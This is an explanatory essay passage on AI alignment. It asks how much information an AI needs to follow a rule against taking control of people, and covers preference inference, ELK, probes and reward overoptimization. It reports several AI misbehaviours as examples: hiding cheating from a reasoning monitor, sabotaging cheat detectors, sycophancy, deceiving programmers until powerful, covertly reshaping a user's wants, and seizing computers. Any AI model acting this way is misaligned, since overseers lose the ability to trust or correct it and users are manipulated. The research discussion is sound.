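A more flexible model might do better. In a forum discussion about teaching concepts to AI systems, Jacob Cannell proposed fitting human behavior with a general template for a goal-seeking agent, with a slot for the utility function. Designers could then give whatever filled the slot to a more capable planner. He thought the template might take a few hundred lines of code. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that if the model described the brain as rational behavior plus noise, the noise would probably be exactly as complex as the brain, because it would have to describe how people think in order to predict what they wouldn't have time to think about. He also doubted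 that the slot would contain what people value. It might just contain a convenient rule for predicting some small part of their behavior.

Cannell then wrote out the equations and found part of the problem himself. They multiply the world model by the reward function, so the fitting procedure could set every reward to 1 and move everything else into the world model. He suggested learning the world model first, with its size limited to that of the human cortex. He thought later versions would probably need to start from increasingly complex models of human-like brains.

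Christiano's comment is a plausible guess about the length of an accurate model of a person. It applies to predicting people and finding out what they want, but not to selecting a concept in an existing model.

### Many goals fit the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann found in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to infer their preferences. They split a person into a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, the complete rule for what the person does in every situation, and tries to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

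An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker. Alice calls Bob's bet with a full house, which he can beat only if he holds one particular pair of tens. If she thinks he is bluffing, she presumably wants the money. But if she thinks he has the tens, she may be trying to lose to him, perhaps to flatter him. The same action can therefore serve opposite goals, depending on what she believes.

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Even so, at least three absurd pairs always fit:

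- The person wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and produces π anyway.
- The person wants everything they do, mistakes included. The reward is 1 for whatever they would do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the highest reward.
- The person fails at everything. The reward is −1 for whatever they would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner always picks the lowest reward.

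All of these have very short descriptions once π is available. For example, the reward function for the person who wants everything they do is

```
def reward(situation, action):
    if action == person(situation):
        return 1
    return 0
```

where `person` is a program for π.

The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity. Applying the planner to the reward function produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. Each absurd pair is π plus a few fixed lines. Its complexity is therefore within a constant of the simplest pair's, and an observer who prefers simple explanations has no reason to reject it. If (p, R) fits, so does −R with a planner that flips the sign back, and the two pairs are about equally simple. The result still holds if complexity includes running time as well as length.

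Someone could invent a programming language in which the right answer is the single character 0. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which short programs can do a few basic operations, such as finding a maximum.

They also argue, but don't prove, that a pair most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it specifies how far every choice falls short of the person's own goals. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable pair has to include the size of this bias for each person and product, whereas in the absurd pairs the shortfall is the same everywhere. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and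 the order of questions can change how someone describes their own values. An acceptable pair therefore contains information that isn't in π.

The theorem doesn't quantify that information. Choosing between a reward function and its opposite takes one bit, but no observation of the person can supply it. Mindermann and Armstrong call the missing information "normative assumptions" and hope that a minimal set, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

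A reader of Armstrong's plain-language account thought a single example might provide most of the information needed. That morning he had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, although he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this rules out a reward function on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward function is easy to reject. But many others remain that are simpler than the right one, and he thought that supplying enough examples to exclude them would amount to building the right one by hand. The reader still expected modest constraints to remove most of the harmful candidates. Another reader suggested requiring a planner that runs quickly and is good at achieving its reward, but noticed that this tends to find subgoals, which people want only as a means to something else.

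The knife example works because everybody already agrees that the man didn't want to be stabbed, so it assumes a small part of the answer. The argument is about how many such assumptions a machine needs. Nobody has measured how much information is missing, but a yes-or-no judgment supplies at most one bit of it. If 10 kilobytes are missing, people could supply them in 80,000 well-chosen answers. If 58 terabytes are missing, each person on Earth would have to give more than 50,000 answers.

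The paper also uses the pair to define control. A system overrides someone's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their behavior scores very badly by their own reward function. This would cover the lie about Maria's button. But the definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make Maria perfectly rational counts as overriding her too. A system trying to satisfy her reward function would then have a reason to take decisions away from her whenever she was likely to choose badly.

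### Simple values and complicated outcomes

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* uses thought experiments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. Wei Dai, who often writes about these questions, has pointed out that complex values are easy to confuse with complex outcomes. A simple rule can produce a varied world. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and the results include orchids, whales and bacteria that live in boiling water. People overlook this when they picture a machine pursuing some simple goal, find the resulting world monotonous, and conclude that what they want must take a long time to describe.

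Dai also thinks that people's failure to come up with a simple utility function for a given task is only weak evidence that none exists. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ thousand-bit strings, and people have considered hardly any of them.

Another participant replied that a brain is full of accidental detail, and that expecting all of it to reduce to simple values would be like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that much of the detail may not matter. When someone with Tourette's syndrome curses at random, their brain produces the cursing but they don't want it, and on reflection people might discard much more. He didn't claim to know how much would be left. So the information in a brain may be an upper limit on the information needed to specify what its owner wants, but only for a designer who already has instructions for extracting it.

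### Writing down a person

A designer could avoid describing what people want by specifying a person and defining the goal as whatever that person would decide under good conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of approach indirect normativity. Christiano (2012) set out a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His version uses what a particular person would decide if they had a powerful computer to help them think. As far as he knew, this was the first exact goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction, but he didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

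The definition needs an exact mathematical description of the person. One way to get it is to record a large amount of the person's behavior and define the person as the shortest program that reproduces the record. But Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that this program might not model a human at all. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program may describe the whole universe, and nobody would learn anything about the person in particular from it.

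Such a program would need about 330 bits, or 41 bytes, to single out one cubic meter at one particular second, because the observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic meters and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. It would also need the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and a way to work out a person's behavior from their atoms. If all of those are simple, the program could be far shorter than a list of one person's synapses. If physics is random, though, the program would also have to record every chance event that made this person turn out as they did, which could take an enormous amount of information.

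The Kolmogorov complexity of a brain could thus be tiny, so it is a poor measure of how much a designer has to know. A short program could simulate the whole universe to find out whether Maria wants to go for a walk, but nobody could run it.

Christiano also worried that an agent with far more computing power could simulate the experiment that is supposed to define the person, and might be able to control its results. The definition would then pick out something whose decisions depended on that agent, much as Kosoy and Appel's AI system could locate itself in the wrong universe. Changing the measure of complexity might fix one of these problems, but no change seems to fix them all.

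### The length of a pointer

The grounding takes much less information if the system already has a good world model. Suppose the model contains a million latent variables and one of them is "this is a human". Since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20, a designer can select that variable with 20 bits. Three such pointers, for "humans", "this system" and "taking control of", take 60 bits, which is less than eight characters of ordinary text at 8 bits each.

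The model may not store each concept in one place. If "human" is a weighted combination of 100 of the million variables, choosing the variables takes about 1,500 bits and giving each a 16-bit weight takes another 1,600, for a total of under 400 bytes. If it is a weighted combination of 10,000 quantities that the designer has already located, the 16-bit weights take 20 kilobytes. Control might also need a short program that compares two predictions, like the function above. Calling `predict` doesn't add to the program's length, because the world model already predicts people.

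Even the borderline cases take little information to settle. A designer could record a thousand yes-or-no decisions about clones, emulations, embryos and so on in 125 bytes. The record would be the same size even if people argued about those decisions for centuries.

These figures are low because they leave out most of the work of specifying a concept. They apply only if the model contains the concept, which Wentworth gives reasons to doubt. The designer must also know which variable to select, and without some other source of information, a 20-bit pointer is as hard to guess as a 20-digit binary password. The designer may also need a new pointer whenever the system reorganizes its model.

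### How inborn drives find other people

Humans are evidence that a drive can come to refer to a learned concept without a specification the size of a brain. Most children want company and approval from other people. Whatever is inborn about those drives has to fit in a 775-megabyte genome, along with the instructions for building the whole body.

The genome can't do this with the kind of pointer just described. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a genome has no direct access to learned concepts. Researchers already struggle to find the concept of a tree in a trained neural network, and he thinks that, for similar reasons, no genome could specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death and makes them afraid. The concept of death forms after birth, probably in an unpredictable place. If people's values refer to such concepts, something in the way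 people learn must connect the two.

A genome can specify crude detectors that work on raw sensory data. Newborn babies turn towards patterns laid out like a face. Newly hatched ducklings follow a large moving object, which is nearly always their mother, and soon learn to recognize her in particular. Biologists call this imprinting. Cannell's best guess is that the brain uses a more general version of imprinting, which he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An inborn detector serves as a rough proxy for the real target of a drive. As the brain learns, the drive becomes attached to whichever learned concept correlates well with the proxy.

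A made-up example shows why a rough detector could be enough. Suppose a child's face detector fires in 80% of the moments when somebody is present and in 5% of the moments when nobody is. Over 1,000 moments, half of them with company, it matches the learned variable "somebody is here" 875 times: 400 with company and 475 without. A variable that has nothing to do with people, and is true half the time, would match about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. Even among a million such variables, none is likely to come close to 875. The drive can therefore attach to "somebody is here", after which a voice in the dark also counts as company.

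The learned concept is better than the detector, but the method doesn't always choose the right concept. "Something that looks like a face is in view" would match the detector more closely than "somebody is here", but it is also true of dolls and photographs. Similarly, goslings that hatch in front of a human may imprint on the human and follow them.

People also care about friends who are far away, whom a face detector can't detect. Byrnes has proposed that inborn detectors in older parts of the brain train a predictor in the parts that learn. The predictor has access to everything the person is thinking, so it can learn to respond to the thought of a friend as well as the sight of one. Such a system must also avoid unlearning that response each time someone thinks of a friend and no face appears. The theory is still a sketch, and neuroscientists have not confirmed it.

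If something like this is right, a drive about people needs a crude detector, a learning rule and a childhood spent among people. The childhood supplies far more information than the genome does, but no designer has to write that information down. An AI system could likewise learn about people from its training.

The comparison is only a limited guide to the control rule. The same genome builds both the drives and the brain that learns, so each can depend on how the other works. Evolution also took an enormous number of generations to produce that genome, so the instructions may be short and still very hard to find. Wanting company is also a much looser goal than never taking control of anyone, and many people with ordinary social drives have willingly taken control of others.

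### Which quantity is brain-sized?

Computation is the quantity most likely to reach the scale of a brain. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* come from an investigation of how much computing power is enough to match human performance, a separate question from how much a brain stores. Joseph Carlsmith, who took part in the discussions, concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough, though he was very uncertain. If a system needed that much to predict one person in real time, predicting how a plan would affect 1,000 people over a year would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations for each plan it considered.

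In practice, the AI could surely use shortcuts, as people do when they predict one another without simulating neurons. But shortcuts are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, and a capable system is likely to create many of those.

| Quantity | Rough size | As large as a brain? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer into a finished world model | 20 bits to 20 kilobytes | No |
| Free-standing recognizer of people in ordinary photographs | A few megabytes | No |
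| Free-standing recognizer of control, including manipulation | Unknown, but it must be able to predict people | Possibly |
| Full description of what people want | Unknown | Possibly, unless it refers to people instead of describing them |
| Computation to apply the rule | Up to the cost of running a brain, for each person and each plan | Yes, if approximations aren't good enough |

The brain-complexity claim is therefore plausible for a designer who has to build a recognizer of control from scratch, or who wants a full account of human values. It is wrong for a designer whose system has already learned a good model of people and keeps the concepts in a usable form, because that designer might need to add only a few kilobytes. But if that added information depends on what people want, Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies that the system can't get all of it by watching people, so somebody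 has to decide the rest.

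## If a trained network already has the concepts, is the problem solved?

A designer could let a machine learn a concept about people from examples and then make that concept its goal. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2001. He wanted to build simple machines that would learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy.

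Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard thought the objection was absurd. He answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of smiles would not fool it.

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) argues that examples don't determine which concept a machine learns, however good it is at recognizing things. Suppose the machine learns from eleven labeled pictures, three of smiles and eight of frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A concept of "smile" that includes a molecular smiley face fits all eleven labels, and so does one that excludes it. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and so 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, so a million labels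 still leave 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 1,000,000). Which of the remaining concepts the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalizations to others.

The essay retells a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network for the US Army. Researchers trained it to tell 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks from 50 photographs of empty forest. It classified 100 more of their photographs correctly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

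Some borderline cases are missing from any training data. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off a ventilator is killing, because nobody there faced that question. People settle new questions by moral argument, and may draw on values that had no effect on the earlier labels. Similarly, labels about ordinary household gadgets would contain little information about a system that could predict Maria's response to everything it might say.

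Even a perfect concept of a smile would be a bad goal. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so the goal would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix their faces into smiles. A commenter added that a machine that foresaw this would behave well early on mainly to mislead its programmers, since the few smiles it got from them would be trivial compared with the number it could produce later.

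In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard later accepted part of the criticism, conceding that his 2001 plan might lead AI systems to alter people so that they express more happiness. He still expected machines to learn human values from data, because translation software had done better with large samples of real text than with rules written by linguists. In his revised design, the system learns a model of each person, lets the modeled person explore a simulated future, and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. The ratings always come from people as they are now, so the system gains nothing by changing what Maria wants. But the ratings still depend on what the modeled Maria notices in the simulation.

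### What language models changed

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that one part of the old problem had become much easier. Earlier writers had worried that machines would follow instructions too literally, like the broom in *Fantasia* that floods the room after Mickey Mouse sets it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, generally did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and rely on its answer about as much as on an ordinary person's judgment.

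On this view, the function missing from the control rule is easy to write:

```
def takes_control(system, humans, outcome):
    question = "Does the system take control of anyone here?"
    return ask_language_model(question, describe(outcome)) == "yes"
```

This function would probably give sensible answers about the locked door and the facts about Maria's bank, even though nobody has defined anything. Barnett distinguished it from mere understanding, because a system that understood people might still lie about an outcome or say nothing, while this function gives designers an answer they can read and use. He claimed that designers would soon have an adequate function to put into a machine, and that getting the machine to care about it was a separate problem. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

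Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected capable systems to predict human judgments well. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into a system's goals, which is much harder than getting it into the system's knowledge. He compared progress on understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he wasn't making.

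Another participant pointed out that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That would take very little code too, but nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger would lack context and be far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and draw on everything the system knows.

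Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wanted a higher standard. Most people know to call an ambulance for a woman in labor if their car has a flat tire, but he thought it much harder to identify a goal that would still be good if a very powerful system pursued it as far as possible. He doubted that ordinary people could do this directly either. The control rule is less demanding because it doesn't have to describe a good future, but it has to work on plans that a capable system chose from a great many.

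Barnett seems right about ordinary cases, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023. Harder cases depend on what a network has learned and how training uses it.

### Would an AI learn the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has done much to develop, gives a reason to expect a trained network to have the concepts. Most details of a tree make no difference to anything a few meters away, but a few facts, such as its height and species, are relevant to a great deal. According to the hypothesis, any mind that learns to predict the world efficiently should therefore arrive at roughly the same summaries of it, and most human words should refer to those summaries. The theorem about natural latents is an attempt to prove part of this.

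*Concept Safety*, a 2015 forum essay, similarly suggested that there may be a best way to organize the data for a given task, and that if so, different learners would tend to find it. In the discussion, Jacob Cannell gave the example of vision. The first stage of the brain's visual cortex learns to break images down into small striped patterns, and so do most artificial networks that learn from natural images. *Concept Safety* predicted less agreement in areas such as abstract mathematics, which people have not practiced long enough for evolution to improve how their brains represent it.

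Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match human ones only partly. He would not be surprised to find the concept of an electron in an AI system, but he expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on how a mind works. For example, a machine that never experiences effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". Wentworth answered that it might still learn what humans find easy to understand, because that helps to predict them, although it wouldn't use the concept the way humans do. Another commenter expects any good predictor of human affairs to represent human values fairly explicitly, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict the mistakes students will make.

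This is a good argument that a system will learn some concept of "human", but a weaker one for "taking control", because people draw the boundary in different places. After a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say a couple were never married, while their friends say they were. A system that predicts both the priest and the friends needs both concepts of marriage, and its data doesn't show which one a designer meant.

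### Reading a concept out of a network

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple test of whether a concept can be read from such a list:

ŷ = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers collect examples, label them as harmful or harmless, and adjust w and b until ŷ is close to the labels. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations extend along it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) applies the formula just before a model starts to answer, to predict whether a request will produce a harmful response. A reliable probe for "someone is being controlled" would be very similar to the weighted pointer described earlier.

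A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A common version of its training minimizes

‖h − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where the dᵢ are the directions in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how much of each one the network uses. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding h. The second penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Researchers hoped that each direction would match a concept that a person could name, such as "cake". A designer could then look through the dictionary for "human".

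Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this method in 2025 by trying to detect users with harmful intentions. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and the researchers saved new jailbreaks for the test. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and the sparse autoencoders did worse. The researchers had expected that a probe using only a few readable directions would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. After these results, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

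Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports that sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat simple methods under difficult conditions. It also warns that accurately rebuilding a network's activations may not make an autoencoder more useful for practical tasks.

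These results count against one tool for finding concepts. They are also encouraging evidence that the network has the concepts, because a simple method found harmful intent reliably.

More recent studies have tested how well such probes work when the model or the data changes. Many report the AUC, which is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

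*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on models from four families, then applied them to two later versions of the same models, one trained to reason step by step and the other to follow instructions in a chat. The AUC stayed about the same, even though further training had rotated the direction for harm by up to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so the old direction still overlapped heavily with the new one. But the cutoff above which a probe should report harm did not transfer from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, could set off such a probe.

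*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) concerns models that are trained on a narrow set of bad examples and start behaving badly in many other ways. Within each model, probes for harmful behavior reached AUCs between 0.75 and 0.95, with the best results in the middle layers. Probes trained on one model also did better than chance on the others, in all 30 pairings.

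Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to fix probes' failures on unfamiliar data. They prompted a model to play harmful and harmless characters, some deceptive and others sycophantic (prone to flattery), and found the main directions in which the characters' activations differed. On ten datasets, probes restricted to these directions generalized better than probes that used all the activations.

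Networks therefore contain usable information about harm and deception, though a probe can confuse a concept with words that often go with it. These studies didn't test for the concept of taking control of someone. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the network's behavior may depend on something else. The control rule matters most when people can't tell from the evidence they have whether anyone is being controlled, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

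### Two concepts that fit every label

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video then looks fine, but the system must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict that video.

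The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the information the predictor has computed. People can't label the complicated cases, so they train the reporter on simple ones in which they are sure what happened, and hope that its answers about the complicated cases will also match the predictor's information.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the system's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the description that applies. The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would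 believe. It gives the answer that person would give, so it is wrong whenever the video would fool them.

The control rule has the same problem, as the earlier example of raters marking transcripts suggested. A household system trained on reviewers' labels for records of its behavior could learn to aim for "no one is being controlled" or for "a reviewer would say no one is being controlled":

| What the system does | Is Maria being controlled? | Would a reviewer say so? |
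|---|---|---|
| Locks her front door | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her that the shop is closed | No | No |
| Lies about the button, and the record shows the lie | Yes | Yes |
| Changes what she wants over months, in conversations that each look harmless | Yes | No |

The first three cases can't distinguish the two goals, however many examples the developers collect. The fourth case can, but it favors the wrong goal. If the reviewer labels it "no control", the label fits the second goal and counts as a mistake for the intended one. If reviewers label 100,000 records and are fooled by 50, the intended goal disagrees with 50 labels and the second with none, because a label is by definition what a reviewer said. With a million labels at the same error rate, the intended goal would disagree with 500, and the second would still fit them all.

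Reviewers will catch more cases if they can read the whole record or use another AI system to search it. This doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the second goal then becomes "a reviewer with these tools would say no one is being controlled". Christiano and colleagues would also add more cameras to the vault, but they think it is dangerous to depend on having more sensors than a powerful system can fool.

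*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes an argument that makes the problem look worse. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", which a network can learn as easily as the rest of their behavior. Random errors would be hard to predict, and averaging over many raters would cancel most of them out.

When the labels fit both goals equally well, the outcome depends on the network's inductive bias. If training favored whichever goal had the shorter description, given what the network already knows, then

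odds of the intended goal = 2^(K(appearance) − K(intended))

where each K is the length of a pointer to that goal in bits. Suppose the intended concept takes 25 bits to select and the reviewer's opinion takes 20. The odds are then 1 to 32 against the intended goal. A better world model might shorten the pointers to 18 and 13 bits, but the odds would stay the same. One commenter on Barnett's essay used this reasoning to argue that better understanding doesn't help by itself, because it makes the wrong goals easier to select as well. Real training follows such a rule only loosely, and nobody knows which of the two pointers is shorter. The simulator needs a model of the reviewer, but a system that deals with people all day would have one anyway.

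Researchers have looked for training methods that favor the translator. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the translator's answer also depends on what is really happening. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary, but they would not depend on what really happened. If simulating the person is easier than translation, this version would be too.

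Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so these counterexamples are possible but not necessarily typical. In a more encouraging experiment from 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually still find the right answer inside the network. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train the probe. This suggests that networks often represent the truth separately from what they have learned to output. But the researchers could check their probes against known right answers, which a reviewer would not have in the fourth case in the table.

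### What optimization does to small errors

A concept that is almost right can still fail badly when a system searches for plans that satisfy it. Suppose a system considers a million plans, 10,000 of which would give it control of someone. Its detector catches 99.9% of those and misses ten, so a plan chosen at random has only a one in 100,000 chance of being one the detector missed. But if control makes the task easier, the ten missed plans may score higher than all the harmless ones, in which case the system will pick a missed plan without deliberately looking for the detector's mistakes.

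In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its ratings and optimized answers against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

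One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the smaller model liked best. They measured the distance from the original model's behavior as

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

and found that the large model's score, counted from where it started, was close to d(α − βd). The two constants depend on the reward model. If we set α = 1 and β = 0.25 to illustrate the shape, the score peaks at d = 2, when the system picks the best of about 150 answers. It is back at its starting point by d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Larger reward models and more data allowed more optimization before the decline, but didn't prevent it.

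More recent systems have failed in similar ways. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. People like being agreed with, so the ratings were an imperfect measure of good answers.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail in the same way. Also in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, while another model read its written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they added a penalty for suspicious reasoning, cheating fell at first. After more training, the model cheated often but no longer wrote down its intention to do so, because the penalty had taught it to avoid reasoning that looked like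 cheating.

A developer who used a linear probe as `takes_control` would face the same risk. A network trained to keep the probe's score low could stop taking control of people, or it could represent control in a direction the probe doesn't measure. Ordinary training can rotate such directions by 35 degrees even when nothing rewards the change.

### Why the learned goal might be good enough

A huge number of functions fit any network's training data, yet networks still generalize well to new questions. An optimist can argue that a learned goal may generalize about as well as the system's other abilities, since it comes from the same kind of network and training. If the system's search did reach situations where the goal gave meaningless results, the system might act incoherently instead of competently pursuing something strange. Developers could also correct misunderstandings with new examples.

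*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* takes this view of language models. Barnett grants that GPT-4 could be hiding its real motives, or predicting what a moral person would say without caring about it. He considers both less plausible than the simple explanation that alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of trained networks do. He also argues that judging work is usually easier than producing it. If that stays true, people could keep supervising systems that outperform them at most tasks. The fourth case in the table is an exception, because a system may be able to change what Maria wants more easily than a reviewer can notice the change.

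The system's concept may not need to match the human one exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares this to image recognition, where networks make some mistakes that no person would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on images unlike their training data. The essay suggests that a system with strange motives could be similarly reliable about refusing to take power over people. Its author still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than humans, and would want to stop as quickly as possible.

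How a system uses its concept also matters. Christiano once objected to the claim that a machine pursuing a concept will always seek its most extreme examples. A cautious system that was uncertain what "good" meant could choose a typical example instead. It would avoid plans that its detector barely passed, and would be less likely to pick one of the ten missed plans.

A system that understands language could also learn its limits from written principles. Training can now give a machine something close to the goal of doing what English sentences mean, which the old objection said it would need first. In 2022, the AI company Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to follow a list of written principles. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its judgments provide the reward for further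 training. A developer could add the control rule to such a list as a single sentence.

A person or model still has to judge whether an answer follows the principles, and that judge can be fooled. The judgments then fit "follow the principles" and "look to the judge as if you follow the principles" equally well. But developers can write into a principle that it applies even when nobody would notice a violation, and a network trained on a great deal of human writing has learned the difference between being honest and seeming honest. The wording might therefore make the intended goal more likely, even though the judgments don't.

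There is some evidence that wording can have this effect. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as by sabotaging code meant to detect cheating. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that said cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. The same behavior led to different general habits depending on how the instructions described it. The researchers could write a suitable instruction because they already knew what the cheating looked like.

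## Can the goal be confined to a domain that contains no humans?

A chess program doesn't need the control rule. Its world is a board of 64 squares, its goal is a property of that board, and its options are the legal moves, of which there are 20 at the start of a game. Its choice takes very little code:

```
def choose(board):
    moves = legal_moves(board)
    return max(moves, key=chance_of_winning)
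```

A program beat the world chess champion in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger. None of them distracts the other player or cuts the power to the hall to win. Nobody had to forbid this, because the programs search only legal chess moves. They represent the opponent only as the source of the other side's moves.

Confining an AI's goal to a domain that contains no humans is a structural constraint. Such constraints limit what a system can do, consider or be rewarded for, and are meant to work without defining anything about people. If developers could build every useful system this way, they could leave "humans", "this system" and "taking control" undefined.

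*Optimizing a Wing Inside a Fluid Simulation* (2020) gives a small example with a more practical purpose. In a program of this kind, a list of numbers describes the shape of the wing, and a simulator works out how air would flow around it. The optimizer adjusts the numbers to raise a score:

```
def utility(shape):
    flow = simulate(shape)
    return flow.lift / flow.drag
```

If 200 numbers describe the wing's shape, the optimizer can only choose among lists of 200 numbers, and scoring a list doesn't give the optimizer control over anyone. It can still choose a bad design. If an error in the simulator gives impossible lift to wings with a jagged edge, a thorough search will probably find such a wing. Engineers would then build it, test it in a wind tunnel and find that it doesn't work, which would waste their time but do no greater harm.

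### Simulated wings and real wings

A wing-design program's utility function depends only on the simulator's output. Forum debates about AI risk in 2012 pointed out that people who see such a program improve "a wing" very well mistakenly assume that a more powerful version would set about improving wings in the world. To have a goal about real wings, a system would need a learned model of the world, a way to find the wings in it and a way to act on them. Its designers would face all the problems of the diamond maximizer.

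The two goals also lead to different searches. Suppose a system that must reduce an airline's fuel use searches for plans in a general model of the world, which contains regulators, mechanics and passengers as well as air. Persuading a regulator to measure fuel use differently might score better than any new wing. A search inside the fluid simulator can't find this plan, because the simulator contains no regulators.

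Confining the goal isn't enough if the AI's options are unlimited. A general-purpose AI with internet access could have the utility function above, which refers only to simulated air. It could test more shapes with more computers, so it would have a reason to take over other people's.

| | Can only propose shapes or plans | Can act in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal: lift in the simulator** | Tests shapes until its computing time runs out | Has a reason to acquire more computers |
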